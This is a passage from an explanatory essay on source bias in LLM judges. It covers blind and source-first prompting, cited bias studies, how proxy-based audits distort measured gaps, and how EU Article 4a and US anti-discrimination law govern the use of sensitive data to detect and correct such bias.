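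In eight conversations the score did not change. The source may have had no effect, or the model may have repeated its first answer to stay consistent, and Loi's design can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could avoid this problem by showing the labelled text to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the blind score, then asking for an explanation of any difference. Howell and colleagues used separate requests for their blind and named reviews but did not ask the model to reconcile them. This approach takes extra requests, as self-calling does.

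The reason a model is required to give can also be a rationalisation. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* almost never mentioned the labels that swayed them. The blind score may also already include bias from dialect or content.

Some forensic examiners object to having background information withheld because they say it makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson. His statistical model shows that irrelevant information can lead an examiner to declare a match on less evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Sequential unmasking partly addresses the examiners' objection because they still receive the relevant information, but later.

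### Asking the model about the source first

A model could instead state the likely source, decide whether it is relevant and only then judge the text. Loi proposes a version of this in which the model answers three questions separately: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source made the argument. Doubt about whether the source made the argument should not lower the model's rating of the argument itself. When an argument also relies on premises the model can't check, the model would assess the logic without regard to the source and use the source only to judge those premises. Loi also says that expectations about a source should come from its public record, not from stereotypes.

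No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure on an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues' two-step prompt for difference awareness is similar and had mixed results, but it asked whether a group mattered to a question, not who had written a text.

There is some indirect evidence that reasoning helps. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on 15 stereotype topics. With reasoning, the average bias score fell from 0.413 to 0.130 for GPT models and from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude models. The changes for Gemini and Llama models were much smaller and not statistically significant. These tests measured stereotyped associations, which may not predict how a model scores an essay. In the Singapore résumé study, explanations did not reliably narrow the gaps.

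Asking a model who wrote a text can also lead it to guess when it otherwise would not. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) asked models to imagine one person who would find a biased statement acceptable and one who would not, then describe each person's demographics. The statements gave no evidence about either person, so the correct answer was "unknown". In one published example, an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters answered "unknown" for both people, while GPT-5.1 assigned demographic traits to both. A prompt that asks for the likely source should therefore offer "unknown" as an answer and require evidence from the text for any other answer.

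Even a well-supported guess leads to errors when the model acts on it. In the essay example, a model that treated the marker as proof that an author belonged to A would be wrong about one author in five. If it then subtracted 6 points from every essay with the marker to undo the graders' bias, B's authors who opened with a question would lose 6 points that the graders had never added.

### Measuring the bias requires knowing the sources

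A company that deletes every record of its applicants' groups can't tell whether its blind judge treats those groups differently. The overall average score would be the same whether the judge treated the groups equally or shifted points from one to the other. Researchers can still test for bias from source labels by swapping invented labels on the same text. But to find a bias against real authors' style or content, someone has to know which group each text came from.

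Organisations that lack this information often estimate it. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a common method that predicts race from a person's surname and neighbourhood, and warns that a predictor trained to make as few errors as possible can still seriously distort an audit. In the essay example, an auditor who assumes that every essay with the marker came from A and every other essay from B will be right about 80% of the essays. But the auditor would compare averages of 74.8 and 71.2 and report a gap of 3.6 points, when the real gap is 6.

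In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the American law professors Prince and Schwarcz list possible remedies that include requiring the collection and disclosure of data about protected groups. They also suggest requiring companies to use models that isolate what other variables predict on their own, as Pope and Sydnor's method does.

A correction based on incomplete measurements can make a bias worse. In the urn experiment, where a participant's report was right 80% of the time, Arnold and colleagues calculated the reliability GPT-5.6 Luna attributed to each participant. When the model used the report, the figure was 0.85 for participants described as Black and 0.81 for those described as white. A developer who saw only those numbers might conclude that the model gave Black participants' reports too much weight. But the model discarded their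 reports far more often, and with the discarded reports included, the figures were 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Lowering 0.85 to 0.81 would have increased the disadvantage to Black participants.

### Privacy and European law

Collecting people's ethnicity or religion creates a record that someone could leak or misuse. Inferring these traits from people's writing also exposes information they never agreed to disclose, and they may have no chance to correct a wrong guess. A prompt that makes a model write down each applicant's likely ethnicity would make and record such inferences on a large scale. Having a separate auditor hold the group data and keep it from the judge is less intrusive.

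European law now allows some use of such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, replacing a provision that covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems with *Article 4a*. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, by the privacy association IAPP.

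Article 4a concerns "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, though general data protection law still covers them. An organisation may process special-category data only exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six conditions:

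- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
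- Its records explain why using the data was necessary.

The article permits this work, but does not require it, for systems that are not high-risk and for users of high-risk ones. In these cases, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked to limit the work to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

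These conditions suit some procedures better than others. The first condition appears to rule out collecting real authors' ethnicity to detect a bias if invented labels on synthetic essays can reveal it. Fitting a model that includes the group and then averaging its predictions over groups needs sensitive data for a limited period, and the developer can then delete it. Guessing every new applicant's religion before each decision would be much harder to justify as exceptional and strictly necessary.

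### American law

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. A method that includes race to remove its influence can look like a violation. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight widely used criminal justice algorithms and found that none used race as an input, largely, they think, because of legal and reputational concerns. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* noted in 2021 that US law prohibited using race as an input to consumer lending models.

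Yang and Dobbie argue that their method should be lawful under the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that limits discrimination by government. The method gives the same prediction for two defendants who differ only in race, whereas an algorithm that leaves race out can still penalise Black defendants through proxies for race. They add that even if a court treated the method as a racial classification, it would be narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. The difficulty, as Prince and Schwarcz describe it, is that the procedure does in a real sense discriminate explicitly in one step to prevent discrimination in the next.

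That debate predates *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision makes it riskier to rely on Yang and Dobbie's argument, although a developer who enters the same race for everyone is doing something different from admissions officers who favour some applicants because of race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually set caps on how strongly other variables may act as proxies for race. Enforcing such a cap would still require someone to hold data on race for testing.

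The legal obstacles are much smaller when the source is another language model, since models have no ethnicity or religion to protect. A developer can record which model wrote each answer, include that label when fitting a judge's scores, and average it out when scoring new answers. But the statistical obstacle is larger, because some models write better answers than others, whereas the essay example assumed two equally skilled groups. The developer therefore also needs an independent measure of quality, such as whether each answer is correct.
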